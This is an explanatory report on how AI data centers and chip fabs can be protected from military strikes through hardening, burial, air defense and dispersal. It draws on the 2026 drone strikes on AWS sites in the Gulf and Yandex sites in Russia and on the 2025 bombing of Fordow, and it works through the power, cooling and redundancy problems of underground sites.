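# Protecting AI Data Centers and Chip Fabs from Military Strikes: Hardening, Burial, Air Defense and Dispersal

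## AI data centers, chip fabs and the ways to protect them from attack

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. A fab, or fabrication plant, makes such chips on thin silicon wafers. Neither can move, both cost billions of dollars, and their owners have mostly planned for fires, storms and power cuts, not for war. In 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers. Governments and companies are now weighing whether they can keep such sites working under attack by burying or strengthening them, defending the air above them, or splitting the work among many places.

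An enemy may strike a data center to put pressure on a government in wartime. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, point out that a single strike hurts both the operator and everyone who relies on it for storage, networking or AI. They think Iran used its strikes to punish American companies and to threaten further attacks. Governments also rely more on data centers each year. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 US agency AI systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security.

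A rival may also want to slow a country's AI program. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, expects the Ukrainian strikes to set Russian AI back, because the supercomputers at those sites run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. He expects almost no effect on the global AI race, in which Russia is years behind. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence that some strategists proposed in 2025, rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. It is less clear how exposed the largest sites are. Most are in the United States, and two Modern War Institute writers think that being on home soil protects American and Chinese sites from all but the most aggressive attacks.

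### The parts of an AI data center

A data center depends on several connected systems. Transformers supply the electricity that runs the chips, a cooling system carries the heat away, and fiber-optic cables carry data in and out.

Companies power a data center by connecting it to the grid, building a power plant next to it, or both. A site may start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection later, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Grid power arrives at high voltage, and transformers in a substation step it down to a level the equipment can use. If the supply fails, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. One large site's plans include 238 of them. They are a short-term measure, since a gigawatt of diesel generators can reach the US threshold for a major pollution permit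 within a few hours of running. Backup capacity well below peak demand is also increasingly common at the largest sites, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center and enough for some 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it into the air. If the cooling stops, the operator has to shut the chips down quickly or risk ruining them. Fiber links the racks and buildings to one another and the site to its users. If a campus loses its outside fiber, users cannot reach the chips, even if the site still has power and the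 chips still work.

Losing any of these parts therefore stops the work. If a site needs six parts and each has a 95 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all six survive is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. If every part has a full duplicate, so that the site loses a function only when both copies fail, the chance rises to (1 − 0.05²)⁶, or about 98.5 percent. Engineers call spare equipment redundancy, and full duplication "2N". The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant data center as one that duplicates everything, including AI chips. But the second calculation assumes that the two copies fail independently, which is reasonable when pumps wear out and much less so when bombs hit. Duplication helps little against a common-cause failure, such as one explosion destroying both the main power supply and the generator beside it.

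Training a large model is especially sensitive to faults because thousands of chips work in lockstep. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculate that if each network link in a new 100,000-chip cluster fails on average once in five years, some link will fail within about 26 minutes. Operators therefore keep spare servers switched on and save the model's state often. In Patel and Nishball's example, this limits the loss from a fault to about three minutes of progress. Spare servers don't help when an attack cuts power or cooling to the whole hall. The company then loses computing capacity and time, but it can still recover the model if it keeps saved copies at another site.

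### Size and visibility

The largest known AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computers can draw 1,246 megawatts. The next largest are Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. These figures exclude cooling and other overhead, which add 20 to 50 percent. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is enough for around a million American homes. *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) gives a total of about 1,680 megawatts for Colossus 2 with cooling. It also reports Elon Musk's statement of December 6, 2026 that the site's computing power capacity would roughly double within about 30 days, though Musk did not list the buildings involved.

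AI data centers will keep growing if present plans hold. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The biggest project in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. These figures are estimates, mostly from satellite images and permits, and Epoch expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

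Published power figures can be off by far more than that. The Modern War Institute article gives 150,000 megawatts for a training cluster of 100,000 chips, which is about a thousand times too high and more than nine times the combined power capacity for computing at all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Patel and Nishball estimate about 150 megawatts. They count 700 watts for each H100 chip and some 575 watts for its share of the server, which comes to 127.5 megawatts per 100,000 chips, and storage and networking add roughly a tenth. A SpaceX filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* supports an estimate of that scale, with about 210 megawatts for 110,000 newer processors that use more power.

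Companies build on this scale because chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, and distance makes that expensive. Cheap optical links reach about 50 meters. Those that reach up to two kilometers can cost two and a half times as much, and longer ones more than ten times as much. The campus must also be in a place that can supply hundreds of megawatts of power. Such a site may cover several square kilometers, which makes it hard to defend at every point but also means a single small weapon is unlikely to destroy all of it.

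Owners cannot easily hide an AI data center. Epoch AI's researchers recognize them in commercial satellite images by the cooling units around the building or on its roof, the rows of generators and the substation, and fill in the details from permits that local governments publish. A state with its own satellites can surely do at least as well. Epoch notes exceptions, such as some Amazon buildings that hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious outdoor cooling, though it expects that design to become less practical as racks use more power.

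### Fabs

Fabs are fewer than data centers and much harder to replace. A fab builds up a chip's circuits layer by layer, in hundreds of steps over several months, in rooms almost free of dust. The companies that design the leading AI chips, such as Nvidia and Google, mostly do not own fabs and order from TSMC instead. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and its only close competitors are Samsung and Intel. A new advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars, requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and depends on engineers who have spent years learning to get a high share of working chips from each wafer. A company that loses a data center can order more chips, given money and time, but the whole industry would have trouble ordering any if TSMC lost its main fabs.

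### The weapons, from easiest to hardest to stop

Small drones launched from nearby carry at most a few kilograms of explosive, and jammers, guns, nets and screens can all stop them. Their advantage is surprise, because they take off inside the country's air defenses and may give only a minute or two of warning. Somebody therefore has to keep watch at the site.

A long-range one-way attack drone is a cheap unmanned aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. The best-known type, Iran's Shahed-136, flies no faster than a light airplane and carries a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms. Guns, interceptor drones and short-range missiles can shoot it down, and strong walls limit the damage from those that get through. But an attacker who can afford hundreds of drones may send more than the defender can engage at once.

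Cruise missiles are in effect small pilotless jets with warheads of up to several hundred kilograms. They fly low, so hills and the curve of the earth hide them from ground radar until they are close. Fighters and surface-to-air missiles can stop them if radar detects them in time. Burying a facility protects it from cruise missiles better than thickening its walls does.

Ballistic missiles burn their fuel early and then fall toward the target on an arc, at several times the speed of sound. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine publication, describes them as normally harder to counter than aircraft and cruise missiles because they are hard to detect and track well enough to shoot. Newer hypersonic weapons can also maneuver at such speeds, which makes it harder to predict where they will come down. Only a few expensive interceptor systems, such as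 the American Patriot and THAAD, can stop ballistic missiles, and a country without enough of them has to build deep underground or spread its computing among many sites.

Penetrating bombs have heavy steel cases that break through earth and concrete before the explosive goes off. They are the main weapon against buried targets, and the United States dropped 13-ton bombs of this type on Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025. A defender can dig deeper into rock or rely on a national air force to keep bombers away with fighters and long-range missiles.

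More destructive weapons are generally less likely to be used. Very few states own heavy penetrating bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, while drones caused the damage to data centers in the Gulf and in Russia. For sites inside the United States, the American Security Project considers physical attacks by Americans more likely than attacks by foreign states. A company that prepares only for the most destructive weapons could spend heavily and still lose its cooling to a cheap drone.

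### Active and passive defense

Military planners divide protection into active and passive defense. Active defense stops the incoming weapon with interceptor missiles, guns or jamming. Passive defense limits the effects of an attack without shooting at anything. It includes burial, hardening (building or shielding a structure so that it survives a given blast or impact), dispersal (splitting capacity among separate sites) and stocks of spares. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count jamming as active when it aims to defeat a particular incoming weapon, but as passive when it runs continuously against many.

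The same doctrine calls for passive measures at every location, even those with active defenses, because a concentrated attack may overwhelm the defenders. Most data centers have no interceptors of their own, so they have to rely more heavily on passive measures. Technology companies have large security teams but, as CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out, no armies or air defenses. An owner can choose to pour more concrete or buy a second set of transformers, but normally depends on the state for air defense.

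Protection can aim to avoid a hit, survive it or recover from it quickly. Interceptors and jamming can help avoid a hit, as can the older military methods of movement, concealment and decoys. A data center cannot move and is hard to hide, so its defenders have fewer options than an army in the field. Hardening and burial help a site survive only to the extent that they protect everything the site depends on, because chips in a deep tunnel still need power from the surface and somewhere to send their heat.

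Recovery depends a good deal on which parts the attack destroyed. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking. If the chips survive, so does most of the investment, and recovery time depends on how soon replacement transformers or chillers arrive. If the chips are destroyed, rebuilding could take years. Sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) needed or expected to need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Meanwhile, the owner would have to find computing elsewhere, and demand for it exceeds supply. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritize geographic dispersion, which keeps some capacity running after a strike but does not protect the site that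 is hit.

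## The strikes on data centers in 2026

Attackers hit data centers in two wars in 2026. Iran damaged Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March and April, and American or Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran. Russia hit data centers in Ukraine in September, and Ukraine hit five in Russia in October. Planners had almost no earlier cases to learn from. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, describes the Gulf strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, meaning data centers where a provider rents computing and storage to many customers.

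### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the region. At about 4:30 p.m. on March 1, "objects" hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report* (2026). Emergency services shut off the building's power and its backup generators while they fought the fire, so extra generators could not have prevented this common-cause failure.

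AWS, Amazon's cloud division, soon confirmed that drones had struck two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the company's notices, lists structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Water can ruin equipment in parts of a building that the explosion did not reach. In Bahrain, AWS had to repair the building and its power and cooling systems and make sure the site was safe for staff.

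The strikes also defeated AWS's usual protection for its customers. AWS divides its cloud into regions and each region into several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power supply, far enough from the other zones that a fire or flood should affect only one. In the UAE, the drones badly impaired two of three zones at once. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two. In Bahrain, only one zone failed at first. A second failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of standard cloud redundancy to the simultaneous damage to several sites.

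Early on March 2, AWS told customers in the damaged Bahrain zone to use the other zones there. About 17 hours later, it urged customers throughout the Middle East to consider backing up their data and moving to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. Customers who had followed only the first advice lost service again in April.

The company's repair estimates also grew longer. On March 2 it first expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours", then at least a day. By the end of April it expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted.

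On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones, or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. It promised its next update for early 2027. The company did not disclose how much data was lost, but it reported that most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still copy.

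### Iran's threats and the disputed Oracle strike

On March 31 Iran threatened 18 American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia. The next day a drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report that NDTV cites. On April 2 Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck both that site and an Oracle data center in Dubai, as bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports.

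Iran's claim to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai is doubtful. Dubai's media office denied it the same evening, according to Airwars, a group that tracks harm to civilians in war. Bahrain did confirm a hit on Batelco, a telecom company that works with AWS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. Early on April 4, debris from an interception damaged an Oracle building in Dubai, according to Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026). The Modern War Institute article lists an Oracle data center among the sites damaged, but the accounts from that week support only damage to an Oracle building from falling debris. That damage shows defenders that a weapon shot down over a site can still harm it.

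RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE data centers, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise. NDTV finds the intent less clear in Bahrain, where the first drone landed beside the building. In October, months after the spring fighting, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and subsea cables would be targets if the war resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for a very large AI campus.

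Iran's own data centers also came under attack. On March 11 a missile hit a data center of Bank Sepah, the state bank that pays much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post expected the damage to delay salaries for a while, and Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* reported that the missile had destroyed the building. Online banking had already failed the day before in an apparent cyberattack, so the missile cannot have caused the whole outage. On April 6 an American-Israeli strike damaged the data center at Sharif University of Technology, which supports Iran's AI platform, according to state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

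### Ukrainian and Russian data centers

Russian strikes in late September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and the equipment of two large telecom companies. A strike on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia claimed the data centers served Ukraine's armed forces. President Volodymyr Zelensky later described Ukraine's own strikes as a response in kind, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*.

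Ukraine's main target was Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine along with taxis, payments, email and a cloud platform with about 64,000 customers. On October 8 drones set fire to its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and the company shut the site down. Further attacks disabled part of a site in Kaluga on October 9 and took a site in Vladimir completely offline on October 11. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the strikes as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on.

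Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike by moving work to its other sites, which it said were running normally, though customers could not always add capacity. Connectivity on its network fell to about 70 percent of the usual level, according to monitoring data in Antoniuk (2026), *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. After the third strike, however, the cloud platform went into emergency mode, and Yandex advised customers to look for capacity outside its cloud.

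Yandex had prepared for a smaller loss. It regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If an operator has *n* equal sites and wants to keep all its services running after losing *k* of them, it can normally use at most (*n* − *k*)/*n* of its capacity. With six sites, that is 83 percent if it plans for the loss of one and 50 percent if it plans for the loss of three. Few companies would leave half their servers idle in peacetime. These figures are only a guide, because Yandex's sites were not equal and Kaluga lost only some of its equipment.

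The outages spread well beyond Yandex because many others relied on it. They disrupted banks, retailers and news sites, and affected users in at least six countries. Two federal systems, one for veterinary oversight and one for tracing pesticides, went into emergency mode, though the responsible agency blamed a power cut in the Vladimir region. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed sessions.

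Yandex arranged for three competitors to take in its customers quickly, but another provider in the same country may face the same attacker. One of the three, VK Cloud, belongs to the same group as the social network VKontakte, and on October 18 Ukraine struck a data center in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte.

Four days earlier, drones had hit a site in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls it the bank's data center and AI hub. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it was still under construction. If so, Sberbank lost more future capacity than working services.

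The sites that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). That figure comes from an October 12 article, when Ukraine had struck only the Yandex sites, so it probably leaves out Sberbank and VKontakte. The three Yandex sites together had a capacity of about 115 megawatts. If both numbers are right, all of Russia's data centers have only about 1,050 megawatts, less than the computers at SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone can draw.

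### Repair times and lost data in Russia

The best-known repair estimate comes from an IT industry source who told the newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take six months to arrive. Other market participants thought it nearly impossible to buy a significant amount of server equipment before the end of 2026, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). The six-month estimate also leaves out the time needed to repair the buildings and to install and test the equipment. Most experts in the Associated Press report expected repairs to take "months, if not years," and Yandex gave no completion date in October.

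Services came back much sooner than the damaged sites could. Most were working again by November 11, a month after the last strike on Yandex. A company can restore a service by moving it to surviving servers, even if the damaged building stays offline for a year. An attacker can therefore disrupt daily life for only a few weeks this way, but can reduce a country's computing capacity for longer, because the relocated services use servers that others could have used.

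On November 10, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud and could not recover the other 2.84 percent, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). It is unclear whether these are percentages of all customer data in the cloud, as Yandex's wording suggests, or only of the data that the strikes affected, as The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports. The loss would be smaller in the second case.

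Yandex attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and a lack of customer backups on the platform. It reported that customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing. Yandex has an interest in this account, which puts part of the responsibility on customers. During the October attacks, it had changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes. Still, the account fits what happened in the Gulf, where the data that AWS could not restore was data that customers had kept in only one place.

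Ordinary users did better than some of the businesses. Yandex had restored 99.55 percent of the data on Disk, its file storage service, by November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). It had restored 99.99 percent by December 2, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Early counts of lost data can therefore be far too high, because files that users could not open in October were not necessarily gone.

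Yandex has since made backups the default on its cloud and is spreading the platform's computing over new, independent sites in the Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Other Russian operators are buying equipment to protect against drones, and some have begun strengthening the defenses around their outdoor engineering systems.

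### The effect on Russian AI

Ukrainian drones hit the sites housing all three of Yandex's supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. Yandex used the machines to train AI models, and their combined capacity is about 50 petaflops, or 50 quadrillion calculations a second. The company has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged them.

The length of the setback depends on the state of the supercomputers, because Russia would struggle to replace their Nvidia A100 chips. Russia was already far behind in AI before the strikes, though Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist quoted by the Associated Press, thinks they put it "far behind in the AI race." Its AI industry was also short of chips and electricity before October. The strikes probably made both shortages worse, but nobody outside Yandex can estimate by how much without knowing what state the supercomputers are in.

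### Copies of data in other places

Customers fared best when they had a copy of their data somewhere the attacker did not reach. How far away the copy had to be depended on the country. In Bahrain, a copy in Europe or Asia was enough, but one in another zone of the same region was not, because AWS eventually lost the whole region. Amazon reported that many of its Bahrain customers were soon running their applications from other parts of the world. Russia is far larger, and three of Yandex's six sites escaped attack, so all the data that customers had backed up within the country survived.

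Ukraine had gone further and stored critical data on servers in allied European countries. The Associated Press credits this with limiting the damage from Russian strikes. Russia would have to bomb a NATO member to destroy those copies. But data abroad is of little use to people who cannot get online, such as the households around Kyiv that lost their connection in September.

Russian companies didn't have this option because the government requires them to store data at home. The rule protects the data from foreign courts and intelligence services but leaves it within range of Ukrainian drones. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that having all the infrastructure and data inside Russia makes it "relatively easier to take down." Without the rule, Russian companies could have moved data to Kazakhstan, where Yandex and VK Cloud already had servers.

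The rule probably contributed more to the long outages than to the permanent data loss. If customers had kept a second copy in Moscow, it would have saved the 2.84 percent just as well as a copy abroad. Servers abroad would have been more useful as spare capacity, which Yandex ran short of after the third strike. The rule would have mattered much more if Ukraine had hit all six sites, or if Russia were as small as Bahrain.

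How much data a company loses also depends on how recent its copy is. A company that copies its data once a night can lose up to a day's work, while one that copies every change as it happens loses almost nothing but pays for extra storage and network traffic. To keep a service running, the customer also needs servers at the second site, software that works there and a way to send users to it. In March, AWS urged its customers to carry out their disaster recovery plans, which helped only those who already had them.

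### Differences from a large AI campus

Nobody has yet attacked a campus where a leading company trains its largest models. The sites hit in 2026 were mostly ordinary cloud data centers, and they were small by comparison. Colossus 2 can draw about eleven times as much power for its computers as the three damaged Yandex sites combined. The damage in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what the same drones would do to a campus that large.

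The weapons were mostly drones with fairly small warheads, yet they put whole sites out of action, which suggests that ordinary data center buildings offer little protection against any military weapon. There is far less evidence about missiles. The one that hit Bank Sepah reportedly destroyed the building, but this is a single case, reported by an opposition outlet. A wall that would have saved Amazon's servers in March might therefore give no protection against a larger warhead.

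Almost everything known about the damage comes from parties with something to gain or lose. Either Iran exaggerates its hits, Dubai plays them down, or both. AWS moved its detailed updates on Bahrain to customers' private dashboards on March 3, and Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte have disclosed little about what they lost. Company notices also omit drones that air defenses shot down far from a data center, so the reported strikes cannot be used to estimate what share of attacks a defense would stop.

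The largest difference is that a bank or retailer mainly stands to lose data, while an AI company mainly stands to lose chips, which backups can't replace. Data is easy to copy, and AWS could send its Gulf customers to ordinary servers in Europe or Asia within days.

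## Putting data centers underground

The chips are the hardest part of an AI data center to replace, but they take up little room. A gigawatt runs fewer than 10,000 racks of current AI chips. At four square meters per rack, including aisle space, they would fit in 40,000 square meters, about six soccer fields. A hall of that size under enough rock is safe from almost any weapon. Supplying it with power and removing its heat are much harder than sheltering the chips, because both power and heat have to pass through the rock.

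### How rock and soil protect

Thick ground can stop a weapon before it reaches a buried data hall, and it weakens the shock of an explosion above. A bomb slows as it pushes earth or rock aside, and it penetrates granite much less deeply than soil. The shock from its explosion weakens with distance as it spreads through more ground. Soil also absorbs some of the energy as its pores collapse. Hard rock absorbs less but can support the roof of a wide hall.

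Engineers often estimate that the distance at which an explosion causes a given shock grows with the cube root of the weight of explosive. An attacker therefore needs about eight times as much explosive to cause the same shock from twice as far away. This is why weapon designers would rather get a bomb into the ground than make it bigger. When a bomb explodes on the surface, most of its energy escapes into the air. According to *Bunker Busters* (Medalia, 2005), getting a nuclear weapon perhaps 10 meters into the ground would increase its ability to destroy deeply buried facilities by a factor of 20 to 50.

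Even if the roof holds, shaking from a strike can wreck equipment. The buildings in the US military's Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a command center that opened inside a granite mountain in Colorado in 1967, stand on large steel springs. Servers could stand on similar mounts.

### Bunkers, mines and tunnels

To build a cut-and-cover bunker, workers dig a pit, build a concrete box in it and put the soil back on top. This works on almost any flat site but usually leaves only a few meters of cover, which is enough to protect against falling debris and the drones that damaged data centers in 2026, but not against a guided penetrating bomb. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, Major General Gary Curtin, who ran the Pentagon's agency for special weapons, recalled in 1997 that American forces had destroyed such bunkers quite successfully in the 1991 Gulf War. Other states had since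 started building into mountains.

Reusing a mine saves the owner most of the digging. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) finds that most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. One is in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the temperature stays at about 12 to 13°C all year. But mines are where the ore is, which may be far from a large power line or a river, and their entrances are not usually designed to withstand bombs.

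Builders usually dig deep tunnels sideways into a mountain, so that the mountain provides the cover. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) reports that many military command centers and missile tunnels lie 100 to 400 meters deep, and a few as deep as 700 meters. According to the report, only nuclear weapons could destroy targets deep underground.

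| Type | Typical cover | What it can keep out of the hall | What may still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-cover bunker | A few meters of concrete and soil | Drones, debris and many missiles that explode on impact | Penetrating bombs and some heavy missiles |
| Reused mine or rock shelter | Tens of meters of rock, sometimes 100 or more | Nearly all missiles and most penetrating bombs | The heaviest penetrating bombs, at shallower sites |
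| Deep mountain tunnel | 100 meters of hard rock or more | All known non-nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |

The depths are approximate because the type of rock matters as well as its thickness. They also apply only to the hall. Every underground site has openings, and an attacker may be able to do more damage through them than through the roof.

### The strike on Fordow

The best public test of deep burial is the American attack on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Stanford CISAC's *The US Strike on Iran's Nuclear Sites* puts its depth at 80 to 90 meters. Israel had no bomb that could reach it. The United States had the 13-ton GBU-57, which the US military says can reach "up to 200 feet underground before exploding" (Al-Monitor 2025). That is about 60 meters, so on paper the plant was at least 20 meters too deep for a single bomb. The gap was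 probably larger, since such published figures rarely specify the type of ground.

American bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on Iran's Fordow nuclear plant on the night of June 21, 2025. The plant's ventilation shafts let the blast travel into the facility, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), so the bombs did not have to break through all of the rock. The attackers also knew the site unusually well, because two officers had studied it for 15 years and helped develop the GBU-57 to destroy it, according to the Pentagon's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025).

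Officials soon disagreed about the damage. President Trump declared the site "completely and totally obliterated," and the White House defended that claim in *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025). A leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency found only limited damage to the centrifuges and a delay of a few months at most, according to Michigan Public (2025). *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Pentagon put the setback at one to two years and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission at "many years," while Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

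These estimates conflict partly because they cover Iran's whole nuclear program, whose recovery would depend on spare centrifuges, uranium stocks and other sites as well as on Fordow. The owner of a buried data center would care more about whether the equipment in the hall survived, and the evidence on that is thin. According to ThePrint, David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, thought the facility was "probably toast," but Decker Eveleth, a satellite imagery specialist, considered the hall too deep for anyone to judge the damage from space.

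Later evidence points to serious damage. In September 2025 the IAEA expected Fordow to have suffered "very significant damage," according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. They add that the plant cannot run again until Iran repairs or rebuilds its ventilation. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, published during the 2026 war, reported that satellite images still showed no sign of restoration at Fordow, but Iran may have decided not to repair a plant that the United States could bomb again. By mid-November 2026 Iran still had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), so nobody outside Iran can be sure how badly Fordow was damaged.

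At Natanz, another Iranian site, the enrichment halls are much closer to the surface, and Albright and his co-authors think that two GBU-57s went straight into a hall. The tunnels at Isfahan are deeper. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told senators that the United States could not destroy them, and American missiles hit the entrances instead. Iran probably regained some access to one entrance by the end of that month. That delay was acceptable for stored uranium, which can sit behind a blocked door for years, but a data center whose cables and pipes ran through the same entrance would have shut down immediately.

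Very few owners will ever face a GBU-57. Only the American B-2 bomber can deliver it, and the United States has a limited stock. But a depth that is safe today may not be safe later. By September 2026 a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test munitions that may penetrate deeper, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). A tunnel can last many decades, and its owner can't easily make it deeper once it is full of servers.

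### Power, air and access

A deep hall can survive a bombing and still stop working. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Earth Penetrator Weapons* notes that conventional forces might defeat deeply buried structures by attacking their power supplies, ventilation systems and exits. At Natanz, for example, the strikes destroyed the main electrical supply and the backup generators, which were both on the surface.

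A gigawatt of electricity normally reaches a site through overhead lines and a substation, both of which are hard to bury. Cables can run underground from the substation to the hall, preferably by more than one route. Backup generators burn fuel and need a great deal of air, so putting them underground requires large intakes and exhausts. A nuclear reactor would not need air to burn its fuel, but it would give off about two watts of heat for every watt of electricity. That would triple the heat the site has to remove, which makes a reactor a poor choice where cooling is already difficult.

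Staff need much less air than engines do, but an underground data center still needs air shafts to supply them and to clear smoke after a fire. Builders fit these shafts with blast valves, which close when a pressure wave arrives. Liquid cooling allows the shafts to be narrower because pipes carry the heat out. Builders also put bends in entrance tunnels, as Iran did at Pickaxe Mountain, a newer complex near Natanz. CSIS thinks the bends there could keep a missile from flying straight in and weaken the shock of an explosion.

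Spare parts and firefighters also have to come in through a tunnel. Crews would take longer to reach a fire than in an ordinary building, and smoke would have fewer ways out.

Burial does not hide the site either. CSIS tracked construction at Pickaxe Mountain for six years with radar and optical satellites, and saw new roads, reinforced entrances and heaps of excavated rock. The satellites could not show the purpose of the halls or their exact depth. Estimates of 80 to 100 meters are based on the volume of excavated rock, which would be the same whether the tunnels slope up or down.

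### Carrying away a gigawatt of heat

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. If water carries the heat out, the flow it needs is

flow = *P* / (*c* × Δ*T*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *c* is the energy that warms a kilogram of water by 1°C (about 4,186 joules), and Δ*T* is the rise in the water's temperature. For one gigawatt and a rise of 10°C, the flow is 1,000,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 23,900 kilograms a second. That is 24 cubic meters, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in less than two minutes. It is more than a third of the average flow of the Thames just above London. A site whose computers alone use a gigawatt needs more, around 29 to 36 cubic meters a second once cooling and other overhead are included.

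Letting the water warm by 20°C halves the required flow to 12 cubic meters a second, and modern AI chips can run on fairly warm water. But the data center still has to discharge the same amount of heat, and regulators often limit the temperature of water returned to a river or lake.

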